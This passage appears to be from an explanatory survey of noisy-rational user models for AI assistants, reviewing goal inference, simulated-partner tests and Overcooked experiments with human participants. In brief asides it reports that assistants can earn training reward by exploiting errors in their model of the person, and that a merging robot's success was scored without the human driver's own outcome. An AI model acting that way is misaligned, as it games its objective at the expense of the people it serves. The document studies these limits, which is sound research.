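# Do assistants that assume noisy-rational users help real people? The human-subject evidence

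## The noisy-rational user model and how an assistant uses it

People who steer a robot arm, move a cursor or build a house in a game rarely tell the machine their goal, so an assistant has to infer it from their actions. To do this, it needs a user model, which is an assumption about how someone with a given goal will behave. One common assumption is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, with random error. Researchers call this the noisy-rational or Boltzmann-rational model, the latter after the Boltzmann distribution in physics.

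Real users also make systematic errors. They misread the controls, keep to habits and improve with practice. An assistant that treats such errors as random noise may misjudge what users want and act on that misjudgment.

### The assistance game

An assistance game is a cooperative game in which a person and an assistant share one reward, but at the start only the person knows what earns it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined the game formally in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, both players see the state of the world, choose actions, see each other's choices and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a hidden parameter, which represents the person's goal and which the assistant never observes. Because the assistant's reward depends on this parameter, playing well includes learning about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that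 there is a best pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the assistant's current probabilities over what the person wants, so the assistant can summarize the history of the game in those probabilities.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains why the person has a reason to act informatively. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person can make two office supplies, and a robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, the person would do best to make two paperclips. A robot that knew nothing else would conclude only that paperclips are worth more than staples, and would make 90 of them, for a value of 46.8. If the person gave up a little immediate value and made one of each, the robot would make 50 of each, for a value of 50.

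Designers of practical assistants often leave out this mutual adjustment. They fix a model of the person in advance, typically assuming the person acts as if no assistant were there, and compute the assistant's best response to that model. The noisy-rational model is a standard choice.

### The choice rule and its one parameter

Let s be the current state and a an action. Let Q(s, a; goal) be the value of the action: the total reward the person can expect after taking it, provided they then pursue the goal well. The noisy-rational model sets

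P(a | s, goal) ∝ exp(beta × Q(s, a; goal))

and divides by the sum of the same expression over all available actions, so that the probabilities add up to one. The constant beta is the rationality coefficient. At zero, every action is equally likely. As beta grows, the probability gathers on the best action. If one of two actions is worth 1 and the other 0, the model predicts the better one 62% of the time at beta = 0.5, 88% at beta = 2 and 99% at beta = 5. Costly mistakes come out as rarer than cheap ones.

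The same formula applies to more than button presses. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, applied it to demonstrations, comparisons between two robot movements, physical corrections and switching a robot off. They treated each behaviour as a choice from a set of options, some of which are never listed for the person. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it continue.

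Much of the model's appeal is that it takes little work to set up. Once the designer has specified the possible goals and the value of each action, only beta is left to set, and no one has to record any users. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) write that, unlike models learned from human data, it can predict behaviour in a new environment without extensive recordings, as long as people there act close to optimally.

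Theoretical arguments also support the rule. Jeon and colleagues derived it for a person who settles for choices that fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average. Of all the choice patterns that fit this description, the noisy-rational one has the highest entropy, meaning it adds the least further structure. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises another derivation, for a person who is at first indifferent between actions and can spend only limited energy finding out which are good. The rule is the best possible policy for such a person, with beta standing for the energy available. Both arguments describe an idealised chooser, and neither gives evidence that actual users' errors are independent of one another.

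Beta is hard to set because a person's choices alone cannot reveal it. If a designer multiplies all the values by ten and divides beta by ten, the predicted choices stay the same. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating beta therefore requires a calibration reward, a task on which the designer already knows what each outcome is worth to the person. When language models are trained on human preferences, the standard approach is to keep beta at one fixed value for the overall noisiness of the feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

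The list of actions also affects the predicted probabilities. Suppose a controller has two buttons that both move a cursor left and one that moves it right. For a user whose goal lies to the right, the rule at beta = 2 gives a 21% chance of pressing one of the left buttons. With only one left button, the chance falls to 12%, even though the user is the same. A designer can avoid this by treating actions with the same effect as one action, as Lazarski and Fisac (2026) do for a block-building task in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*.

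### Observe, update, act

The assistant works in a loop. It observes an action, updates its probabilities over the goals, acts on them, and waits for the next action. The update is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(goal | all actions so far) ∝ P(latest action | s, goal) × P(goal | earlier actions)

For each goal, the assistant multiplies the probability from the previous round by the probability that the choice rule gives to the latest action under that goal. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With a short list of goals, the program can do this calculation exactly by scoring every goal, as in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), a system that infers people's goals from descriptions in ordinary language. With a very large set of possible goals, the sum has too many terms to compute, so designers use approximations.

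Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, ran the loop with live participants. Each participant moved an avatar around a screen to complete five or six tasks as fast as possible, while a virtual robot worked on the same tasks. Participants could not tell the robot where they were heading. At each step, the robot compared the avatar's new position with the position of every remaining task. A move closer to a task raised the probability that it was the goal. The robot then assumed the participant would do the most probable task next, recalculated the fastest way to divide the remaining work, and moved accordingly. When dividing the work, it assumed that the participant would behave optimally from then on.

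The simplest policy is for the assistant to act on the most probable goal. Other policies consider how good each possible response would be under every goal, which matters when a wrong guess does more harm than a right one does good. The robot in Lazarski and Fisac's block-building task chooses its actions this second way.

### A user who thinks the controls are inverted

In a simple example, an assistant helps a user move a cursor to one of two goals, A on the left or B on the right. At the start, the assistant considers them equally likely. Pressing toward the user's goal is worth 1, and pressing away from it is worth 0. The user wants B but believes the controls are inverted, and so presses left three times.

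At beta = 2, the choice rule gives a left press a probability of 0.881 under A and 0.119 under B, so each left press multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 7.4. After three left presses, the odds are about 403 to 1 and the assistant gives A a probability of 0.998. At beta = 0.5, each left press multiplies the odds by only 1.65, and the assistant gives A a probability of 0.82 after three.

The lower beta only delays the error. At any beta above zero, each left press still counts as evidence for A, and twelve presses at a beta of 0.5 produce the same confidence as three at 2. Only a beta of zero avoids the mistake, but then the assistant can't learn from any user.

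The assistant can also allow for a mistaken belief. If it keeps beta at 2 but gives probability 0.2 to the user believing, throughout the session, that left means right, three left presses now have two reasonable explanations. The user may want A and understand the controls, or may want B and have mixed up left and right. The probability of A is then about 0.80.

| Probability the assistant gives to A | 1 left press | 2 presses | 3 presses | 10 presses |
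|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational, beta = 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |
| Noisy-rational, beta = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Beta = 2, with probability 0.2 of a lasting inverted belief | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last row levels off at 0.80 because additional left presses fit both explanations equally well. Only the assistant's starting assumption that four users in five understand the controls still distinguishes them.

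This difference changes what the assistant does. Suppose steering toward the right goal is worth 1, steering toward the wrong goal is worth -9, and waiting is worth 0. Steering toward A is then better than waiting only when the probability of A is above 0.9. The noisy-rational assistant steers toward the wrong goal after the second press with beta = 2 and after the fifth with beta = 0.5, while the assistant that allows for the inverted belief waits.

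Waiting does not yet help the user, and this assistant still assigns A the higher probability. To do better, it needs a different kind of evidence, such as a short practice task with a known target. If the target is on the right and the user presses left three times, the probability of an inverted belief rises from 0.2 to 0.99. Three more left presses on the real task would then give B a probability of 0.988.

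In this example, it matters a lot that the user's confusion lasts. If the user instead had a 0.2 chance of being confused at each press, independently of the other presses, the effect would be the same as lowering beta from 2 to about 1. After three presses, the assistant would still give A a probability of 0.95. A noisy-rational model can account for this random confusion but not for lasting confusion, because it treats each error as independent of the previous one.

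Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate the same gap with a walk to work. A person can take route A, B or C, and B is the shortest, but the person takes A four days in a row. Any neighbour would guess A for the fifth day. If the assistant already knows that the goal is to reach the office, however, a noisy-rational model predicts B with the same confidence as on the first day, because the four earlier choices don't change its prediction.

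The noisy-rational rule also doesn't account for users improving with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the rule describes an inability to pick the best action and does not model learning. To represent improvement, a designer has to add something, such as an estimate of the rewards that becomes more accurate over time.

Raising beta does not always solve the problem either. In Lazarski and Fisac's task, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the first shape requires a block at the side, while for the second a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. The person wants the first shape and places a block at the side. If the robot previously gave that shape probability b, its new probability is at most 2b/(1 + b), even with unlimited beta. When b is below one third, this stays under one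 half and the robot goes on to build the wrong shape. The person has made no mistake, but the robot interprets the move as if the person were working alone, when the person could have meant it as a signal.

### Alternatives to the model

Learned human models are predictors fitted to recorded human actions, without the assumption that people choose near-optimally. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to predict the next action from the current state or the history. Such a model can pick up habits that nobody thought to write down, but the recordings take time to collect and clean, and a model trained in one environment may not work in another.

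Belief-aware models represent what the person believes about the machine, the world or the partner's intention. The third row of the table is a very small model of this kind. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a fuller one, which estimates the beliefs of people playing a landing game from their behaviour on tasks with known goals.

Some models change the noisy-rational formula itself. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes letting beta vary with the situation, so that a person can be reliable in one place and erratic in another, though Lerner did not run the main experiments. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies (complete plans of what to do in every state), so seeing a person take route A for a few days raises the predicted probability that they will take it again. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents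 with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) infers how much computation a person puts into planning. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) separates mistaken goals, mistaken plans and slips in carrying a plan out. This added detail makes exact goal inference, which is easy under the noisy-rational rule, intractable.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

An experimenter can test a user model against a perfectly rational model, a noisy-rational model, or no assistance. A good result in one test is only weak evidence of a good result in the others.

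A perfectly rational model, which is the noisy-rational rule with unlimited beta, is a weak baseline. In the cursor example, one left press would reduce the probability of B to zero. If the user then pressed right, that action would be impossible under the only remaining goal, and the assistant could not update its probabilities. Almost any allowance for error will improve on this, so when a noisy-rational model does better, the result shows that people make mistakes and that the assistant should expect them, but not that the mistakes follow the noisy-rational pattern.

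Comparison with a noisy-rational model is a more demanding test, and it is the one needed for a learned, belief-aware or changed-rule model that is claimed to improve on the standard one. The result depends on how the experimenter set beta, since a badly chosen value can make the standard model look worse than it is. The comparison also doesn't show whether either assistant helped users. For example, users might need 60 seconds for a task on their own, 80 with an assistant that assumes perfect rationality, 70 with a noisy-rational one and 65 with a belief-aware one. Each user model improves on the one before, but all three assistants make users slower than they are alone.

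*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula for the case in which an AI system offers information and the person decides. The improvement over the person alone equals the value of the AI system's information minus the loss from the person's imperfect use of it. If people trust the advice too much or count the same evidence twice, the loss can exceed the value of the information, and they do worse than they would have alone. Only a comparison with unassisted people can show this.

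An assistant that acts can harm a person more directly, by acting on a mistaken model of them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) reports simulations of users who are still learning which of several options gives the highest reward. Assistants that correctly modeled how users learn reduced losses for all four kinds of imperfect learner. Assistants that assumed users were noisily optimal, and so ignored their learning, could leave them worse off than no assistance. The noise in that model was simpler than the exponential rule, and the users were programs, so the result shows that this harm is possible but not how often it happens to real people.

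Some experiments with real people leave out the unassisted condition. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, included it by having participants build houses alone as well as with assistants. Liu and colleagues instead compared their goal-inferring robot with one that re-planned only after the participant had reached a task, and with one that kept to its first plan unless it became unworkable. Participants finished faster with the goal-inferring robot and rated it more highly, which is good evidence that anticipating a partner's next move helps. But all three robots did part of the work, so the experiment did not show how participants would have done alone. Some layouts also included tasks that needed both players at once, so a participant could not have finished those layouts alone.

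## Tests without a live user: recorded actions and simulated partners

Experiments with live participants are slow and expensive, and with cars or robots they can be dangerous. Many researchers therefore test user models without a live user. Some measure how well a model predicts recorded human actions. Others pair an assistant with a program that stands in for the person, called a simulated partner or human proxy.

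### How the tests work

In a prediction test, the model receives the situation at each recorded step, and sometimes the person's earlier actions. It assigns a probability to every action the person could take next, and the researcher compares these probabilities with what the person did.

Accuracy is the share of steps on which the person took the action that the model rated most probable. Cross-entropy also takes the model's confidence into account. It is the average, over all steps, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual action. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a step scores 0.69 if the model gave the action a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it gave a probability of 0.1. A model that always gives six actions equal probability scores 1.79.

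Both measures can mislead when one action is much more common than the others. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) report that people playing Overcooked, a cooking game for two, wait on about 55% of time steps because the game runs fast. A model that always predicts "wait" would be right more than half the time, even though it contains no information about players' goals.

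In a test with a simulated partner, the assistant uses the user model being tested, while a separate program acts as the person. That program may imitate recorded players or follow rules the researcher wrote. The researcher usually measures the reward the two earn together. A low reward may mean that the user model is poor or that the simulated partner doesn't behave like a person.

### One policy per person

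Laidlaw and Dragan used both recorded actions and simulated partners to test the Boltzmann policy distribution, their model that applies the exponential to whole policies instead of individual choices.

Laidlaw and Dragan start from the noisy-rational model for a whole sequence of actions, in which the probability of a sequence is proportional to the exponential of beta times its total reward. They show that this model is equivalent to assuming that everyone follows the same random policy, so a person's earlier mistakes do not change its predictions.

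The Boltzmann policy distribution instead sets

P(policy) ∝ exp(beta × expected total reward of the policy)

Each person draws one policy at the start and keeps it. A policy with a small detour earns slightly less than the best one, so it is only slightly less probable, but a person who draws it makes the detour every time. After each action, the model uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of policies that would have produced it. It predicts the next action by averaging the predictions of all policies, weighted by their updated probabilities.

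Before accounting for rewards, the model also needs a starting assumption about how consistent people are, which Laidlaw and Dragan set with a parameter called alpha. When alpha is low, most policies take nearly the same action every time they reach a given state, and their actions vary more when alpha is high.

Suppose a person repeatedly reaches a fork where both paths are equally long, so neither choice is better. After n right turns in a row, the probability of going right again is (alpha + n) / (2 × alpha + n).

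| Probability of turning right next | No earlier turns | After 1 right turn | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Policy distribution, alpha = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Policy distribution, alpha = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Laidlaw and Dragan used 0.2 for most of their experiments, and it predicted real players better than 1 did in all three kitchen layouts they tested.

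There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated the distribution with a neural network. The network receives the current state and a vector of 1,000 random numbers, and each vector produces a different policy. They trained the network to increase the reward its policies earned, while a second network penalised it for losing variety. They then drew 50,000 policies, ran each one in the game and trained a sequence model on the results to predict the next action from the earlier ones. This required no recordings of people, but the designer had to know the reward, which in Overcooked is for delivering soup.

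### Predicting recorded players

Laidlaw and Dragan first tried the policy distribution on simulated walkers, who went back and forth around an obstacle to pick apples. Each walker had a usual direction and kept to it between 50% and 100% of the time. The policy distribution's advantage over the noisy-rational model was largest with the most consistent walkers. It also did better with walkers who chose a direction at random each time. Those walkers never turned back halfway, and the policy distribution learned to predict that habit too.

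The test on real people used recordings Micah Carroll and colleagues had made of pairs playing Overcooked for about three minutes at a time. Laidlaw and Dragan compared the policy distribution with a noisy-rational model, with behaviour cloning trained on other recorded players, and with a self-play agent trained with copies of itself. The noisy-rational model and the self-play agent predicted players no better than random guessing in any of the three layouts. The policy distribution came close to behaviour cloning, although it had seen only the earlier part of the same game.

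Waiting explains some of this. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed all the steps on which players waited, the noisy-rational model's predictions improved, but it still did worse than the other two. On the remaining steps, the policy distribution was slightly less accurate than behaviour cloning. A version of the policy distribution with no information about the reward at first seemed to rival the best models, but it was mostly predicting "wait" and did poorly on the remaining steps. The full model's success therefore depends on information about players' goals as well as their habits.

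The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the noisy-rational model. Laidlaw and Dragan set beta at 10 for both models because lower values produced players who earned almost nothing, not because of how well it predicted people. A beta of zero amounts to random guessing, so a value fitted to the recordings should do at least as well as guessing and might do better. But no value of beta would let the model learn from a player's earlier mistakes. In each layout, Laidlaw and Dragan found a player who returned to the same state several times and repeated the same poor action. The policy distribution adjusted its prediction, while the noisy-rational model kept predicting a different action.

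### Predicting people who plan only so far

People can also make lasting errors because a good action is hard to find. Suppose two mazes have equally long routes to the same prize, but one route takes much more searching to find. The noisy-rational rule predicts the same behaviour in both mazes because it depends on the value of each action, not on the effort needed to work that value out.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* replaces random noise with a planning budget, the number of planning steps a person takes before acting. The model infers budgets from behaviour, along with any unknown rewards. This inference is practical for planning methods that improve an answer step by step, because one run to the largest budget also produces the answer for every smaller budget.

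The paper compares prediction accuracy in mazes, a colour-description game and chess. In the colour game, one player describes a target colour so that another can pick it out from three colours, and the model predicts the target from the description.

| Task | Whose actions | No planning | Comparison model | Budget model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Simulated agents | 5% | 20% | 44% |
| Colour game, grouped by player skill | People | 83.3% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
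| Colour game, grouped by difficulty | People | 83.3% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess, grouped by player rating | People | 42.06% | 43.77% | 44.17% |

The large gain in the mazes came from agents the researchers had programmed to plan with limited budgets, so the budget model's assumptions were exactly right. With real people, the difference was small, and in one version of the colour game the noisy-rational model did better. The chess test did not include the noisy-rational model. It compared the budget model with another search model, which had a fitted setting for how widely it explores moves.

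The budgets may still be useful for other reasons. The budget model assigned larger budgets to stronger chess players and to games with more time per move. In the colour game, speakers in the least successful pairs fitted a model of a speaker who describes colours literally, while those in better pairs sometimes seemed to consider how the listener would interpret a description. The paper suggests, but does not test, that an assistant that knew a person's budget could give a well-chosen hint, such as which way to turn at the start of a maze.

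### Testing assistants with cloned players

Laidlaw and Dragan next trained partners for Overcooked and paired them with a human proxy in the same three layouts (Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination). They trained the proxy by behaviour cloning on recordings kept out of the partners' training data. Each pair played 1,000 games of about a minute each from every arrangement of starting positions.

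Partners trained to work with the noisy-rational model tended to do poorly. Partners trained with the policy distribution did consistently better in all three layouts. Their results approached those of partners trained with a behaviour-cloned model, which required recordings of people in each kitchen, but did not exceed them in Forced Coordination.

The proxy never played alone, so there was no unassisted condition. The nearest equivalent was the proxy paired with a second cloned player, which Laidlaw and Dragan used to approximate a team of two people. The partner trained with the behaviour-cloned model scored higher than this pair in every layout, but it had the advantage of having trained with the same kind of model that later played the person. The policy distribution did not have this advantage, which makes its results more impressive.

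Laidlaw and Dragan trained some partners with a memory of the person's earlier actions, so that they could adapt to each player. These partners did about as well as those without memory. The researchers suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train. Most of the improvement cannot have come from learning an individual's habits during the game, because partners without memory could not do that. More likely, training with many different, consistent players made the partners more robust.

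### How much data a learned model needs

A designer choosing between a structured model and a learned one needs to consider how much data is available and whether the structure is correct. Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues (2019) studied this choice in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, using a driving simulation in which a robot car had to merge into traffic near a human driver. The human drivers were all programs, so the researchers could control exactly how wrong the structured model was.

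The structured model assumes that the driver chooses the best plan for a reward with several parts, including avoiding collisions, staying in lane and making progress. The robot only has to learn how much each part matters to the driver. This model is stricter than the noisy-rational one because it assumes the driver makes no random errors. It also assumes that the driver can see the robot's future plan. The black-box alternative was a neural network that learns to predict the driver's actions directly.

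Both models were first trained on recordings of a driver alone on the road. Even with only this data, the robot with the structured model could merge in front of the driver, because the model included the driver's wish to avoid a collision and so predicted that the driver would slow down. The network's data had no examples of a driver reacting to anyone else, so its robot let the driver pass and merged behind.

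More recordings did not solve the network's problem. In the extra data, a robot car drove near the driver at constant speed, and the driver reacted only mildly. Choudhury and colleagues then let the robot collect its own data, but it never tried to merge in front, so the data contained no examples of a driver making room. The network needed about ten times as much data to match the structured model, and did so only when the data came from a robot that already planned with the true driver program, which nobody has for real drivers.

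Choudhury and colleagues then tested eight drivers, altered so that the structured model was wrong about them. Some had blind spots or planned only one step ahead. Others panicked and stopped when a car came close behind, or tried to stay in front of the robot. The structured model did better at first with all eight, but the network caught up in most cases.

Choudhury and colleagues state in their abstract that black-box approaches eventually dominate when enough interaction data is available, but in their merging experiments the network never overtook the structured model. They attribute this to a peculiarity of their planner and still expect a learned model to do better in general. Their results are good evidence that structure helps when data is scarce, but weaker evidence about what happens when data is plentiful.

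A designer can also combine the two approaches. Yang and colleagues assume that people usually act closer to optimally than at random. They train a self-play agent across a huge range of Overcooked kitchens, then start behaviour cloning from its network. The network only has to learn from the human data how people differ from a near-optimal player, and with enough data it can still learn any behaviour.

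The cloning data came from a simulated person playing one game in each of 40 kitchens, and they tested this in five others. Plain behaviour cloning had a cross-entropy of 1.60. With the optimal starting point, it was 1.70, or 1.61 if only the last layer of the network could change. The new method brought no improvement on this measure.

The difference appeared when each model played with a copy of itself. Plain behaviour cloning delivered no soups in any of the five kitchens, because it had learned to predict waiting too often and eventually got stuck. The models with the optimal starting point delivered soups and earned rewards much closer to those of the simulated person.

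This carried over to the assistants. Partners trained with the improved models earned the most with the simulated person in almost all kitchens, though sometimes by small margins. Partners trained with plain behaviour cloning did worse than self-play agents, which assume that the other player acts as they do. Laidlaw and Dragan had found the opposite order, but they trained a separate model for each kitchen and gave it hand-picked features of the game. Yang and colleagues gave their models the full state of the game and tested them in new kitchens, which is harder. A learned human model can therefore be worse than assuming optimal play if it does not learn the task well enough.

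The design of the simulated person may have favoured the new method. In the main experiments, it picked its next task and planned how to do it, but waited at random half the time. It was slow but had few of the lasting bad habits that Laidlaw and Dragan found in real players, so a near-optimal starting point suited it well. In preliminary experiments, Yang and colleagues found similar results with two other simulated people who made noisy-rational errors, though the errors were again independent of one another. Yang and colleagues note that the method still needs testing with real people.

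### What a simulated partner leaves out

The simulated partners in these studies do not learn from the assistant. If an assistant keeps blocking a cloned player, the player responds with the same probabilities the fiftieth time as the first. A person might find another route, or get annoyed and stop using the assistant.

Yang and colleagues saw that self-play agents often forced the simulated person to change direction, while partners trained with the improved models stayed out of the way. The simulated person made a new plan and carried on, so the interference lowered the score only through lost time. An assistant can keep getting in the way while the team still earns a good reward, and a simulated person cannot object.

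Yang and colleagues chose simulation partly because real users adapt to an assistant, which would make it harder to isolate the effect of the starting point. That is a good reason when comparing training methods, but adaptation also affects whether assistance works in practice. People may learn to work around a poor assistant or come to rely too much on a good one.

Cloned players can also behave strangely in situations that their training data does not cover. An assistant gets more reward in training by exploiting errors in its model of the person, which can lead to situations that rarely occur when two people play together. How researchers handle these situations can affect the score. Carroll and colleagues made their cloned players act at random if they stayed in one state for too long, but Laidlaw and Dragan did not use this rule.

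Which simulated person is most realistic depends on whether a researcher wants realistic actions or realistic results. Yang and colleagues fitted one version to how often people wait, and it predicted recorded human actions better than another version did, with a cross-entropy of 1.62 compared with 3.19. The other version came closer to the rewards that people earn.

Better predictions do not always lead to better decisions either. One of Choudhury and colleagues' altered drivers aggressively tried to stay in front of the robot. The structured model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down, so the robot merged in front. The robot's planner looked only a short way ahead, and with an accurate prediction it would have held back. But merging in front earned more reward over the whole drive, so the wrong prediction produced the better result. Choudhury and colleagues also describe a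 situation where the robot starts behind the driver and speeds up to make them move aside. In that situation, random predictions would be as useful as accurate ones.

In both cases, "better" means a higher reward for the robot. The experiments did not score the driver's own reward, so a merge could count as a success even if it left the driver worse off.

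## Live experiments in a cooking game

To see how real people respond to different partners, many researchers use Overcooked, the cooking game from the tests with simulated partners.

### The game and its kitchens

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, adapted the game from a commercial video game of the same name. Two players each control a chef in a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and the players try to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

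Most studies use some or all of the five original kitchens:

| Kitchen | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | There is little space, so players easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Players work in separate rooms, one better placed for filling pots and the other for delivering soup |
| Coordination Ring | Players walk around a loop and block each other unless they go the same way |
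| Forced Coordination | One player has the onions and dishes, the other has the pots and the delivery point, and neither can deliver a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Players can carry onions around a long counter, but passing them across it is faster |

Both players know that the aim is to deliver soup. Unlike the assistant in an assistance game, the agent therefore has no hidden goal to infer, but it still has to predict how its partner will play. A wrong prediction can hurt the team. In a small example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent chooses an option worth 8 if its partner then makes the best move, but the partner makes a different move and the team gets 1, the worst possible result. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake would have helped the agent.

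Players also see the whole kitchen, so they have little reason to hold false beliefs about it. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original game does not adequately test coordination with new partners, and introduces a version that can limit players' view to nearby squares and change the recipe.

### An agent trained with a human clone

Carroll and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded pairs of them playing in each kitchen for about 1,200 steps. After they discarded incomplete and very low-scoring games, about 16 recordings per kitchen remained. They split the recordings in half and trained a behaviour-cloning model on each half. One model was the agent's training partner, and the other was the simulated person for testing.

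When paired with copies of themselves, most clones scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

The agent learned by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible alongside the clone. In most kitchens, an agent that trained with the clone from the start tended to let the clone do the work, so Carroll and colleagues had it practise with itself first. They compared this clone-trained agent with a self-play agent and a population-trained agent, which had learned by playing in a group of three agents. The self-play and population-trained agents did very well with the partners they had trained with, but they did much worse than the clone-trained agent when paired with the simulated person.

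A planning program that assumed an optimal partner had similar trouble in the two kitchens where Carroll and colleagues could run it. It seemed to lose much of its score because its plans relied on its partner moving without delay. This program is the study's closest match to a perfectly rational user model, but Carroll and colleagues did not test it with live players.

In the live study, 60 people from the same marketplace each played in all five kitchens with one of the three learning agents, for about a minute per kitchen. The type of agent had a significant effect on reward (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01). Teams with the clone-trained agent earned more than teams with the self-play agent (p = 0.01) or the population-trained agent (p < 0.01) in follow-up tests corrected for multiple comparisons. The clone-trained agent did better than both other agents in three kitchens and about as well as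 the better of them in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Carroll and colleagues attribute its lack of an advantage in those two kitchens to the poor clones there.

These figures exclude 41 games from a study of at most 300. Some had broken recordings. In others, people made little effort to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail. With the removed games included, the clone-trained agent still beat the population-trained one (p < 0.01), but its advantage over self-play was no longer significant (p = 0.06). Carroll and colleagues report F(2,250) = 4.10 with p < 0.01 for the overall effect, although an F of that size corresponds to a p of about 0.018. Removing uncooperative players makes sense in a test of teamwork, but it makes the evidence for an advantage over self-play look stronger than it is.

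The study is only indirect evidence about the noisy-rational assumption, because none of the losing agents used it. They expected a partner who played as they did. A self-play agent may expect its partner to go clockwise around Coordination Ring because its copies always did. A noisy-rational model would give both directions the same probability if they were equally good. Laidlaw and Dragan trained partners for noisy-rational players in this game, but tested them only with simulated people.

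### How people worked around the agents

The clone-trained agent's advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the other agents, which the simulated person could not do.

Two examples come from watching the games. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-trained agents always carried soup to the delivery point by the same path, even when the person was standing in the way. People worked this out and kept clear. In Coordination Ring, these agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one particular direction, and they kept colliding with people who went the other way until those people gave in. The clone-trained agent could also be inflexible, sticking to the shorter path when it carried a dish to the pot, but with onions it tended to follow the person's choice of direction.

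The team's score therefore doesn't show how much the person had to adapt. Similarly, in a live study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played with an AI partner tended to take over the deliveries and do less of the onion work, with no visible change in the team's score. For this reason, many later studies also ask people what they thought of each partner.

### Human data or varied partners

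Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation for their result. The clone behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent that trained with it met a wider range of situations, and any varied partner might have worked as well, human-like or not. They thought this unlikely, partly because the population-trained agent should also have been more robust but had the same problems. However, its training population had only three members, and agents that learn together can settle into the same habits.

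In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that each could develop its own way of playing, and saved an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. A new agent then learned to play with all 96 versions, which no longer changed, so it had to adapt to them.

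In the live study, 114 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, each played 20 one-minute games across the five kitchens. They played with agents from every training method and received ten cents for each soup. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred.

The Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups with people than the clone-trained agent, the self-play agent or an agent from a population of 32 that had learned together (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred it to all three, although the preference over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047). The clone-trained agent again beat the self-play agent (p < 0.001), which supports Carroll and colleagues' main finding in a larger sample.

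When Strouse and colleagues trained the agent only with fully trained partners, rather than with partners of varied skill, it delivered far fewer soups with people (p < 0.001). One likely reason is that real players often stand still, which skilled self-play agents rarely do. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also used both pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others stayed stuck until the participant moved.

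The comparison between human data and varied partners was uneven. The clone-trained agent practised with one clone, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent with 96 partners. Strouse and colleagues also had only five human recordings per kitchen, and they used half of that data to build the simulated person for testing. Carroll and colleagues kept 12 to 17 recordings per kitchen. The result shows that many artificial partners can be better than one clone trained on little data, but not what a similarly large set of human-like partners would achieve.

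Liang, Chen and colleagues made a more even comparison in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024). They trained a generative model that converts a recorded game into numbers describing a player's style and can then produce actions in that style. Choosing new numbers creates a new partner, so the agent can practise with far more partners than the recordings contain. The recordings can come from people, simulated agents or both.

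Liang and colleagues recruited eighty people through Prolific for a study of nine agents. They used Counter Circuit and a harder kitchen of their own, Multi-strategy Counter, where players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The standard agents included Fictitious Co-Play, a clone-trained agent and two other population methods. One, from Zhao and colleagues' *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021), rewards simulated partners for variety. The other, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), searches for partners whose ways of playing do not work well together.

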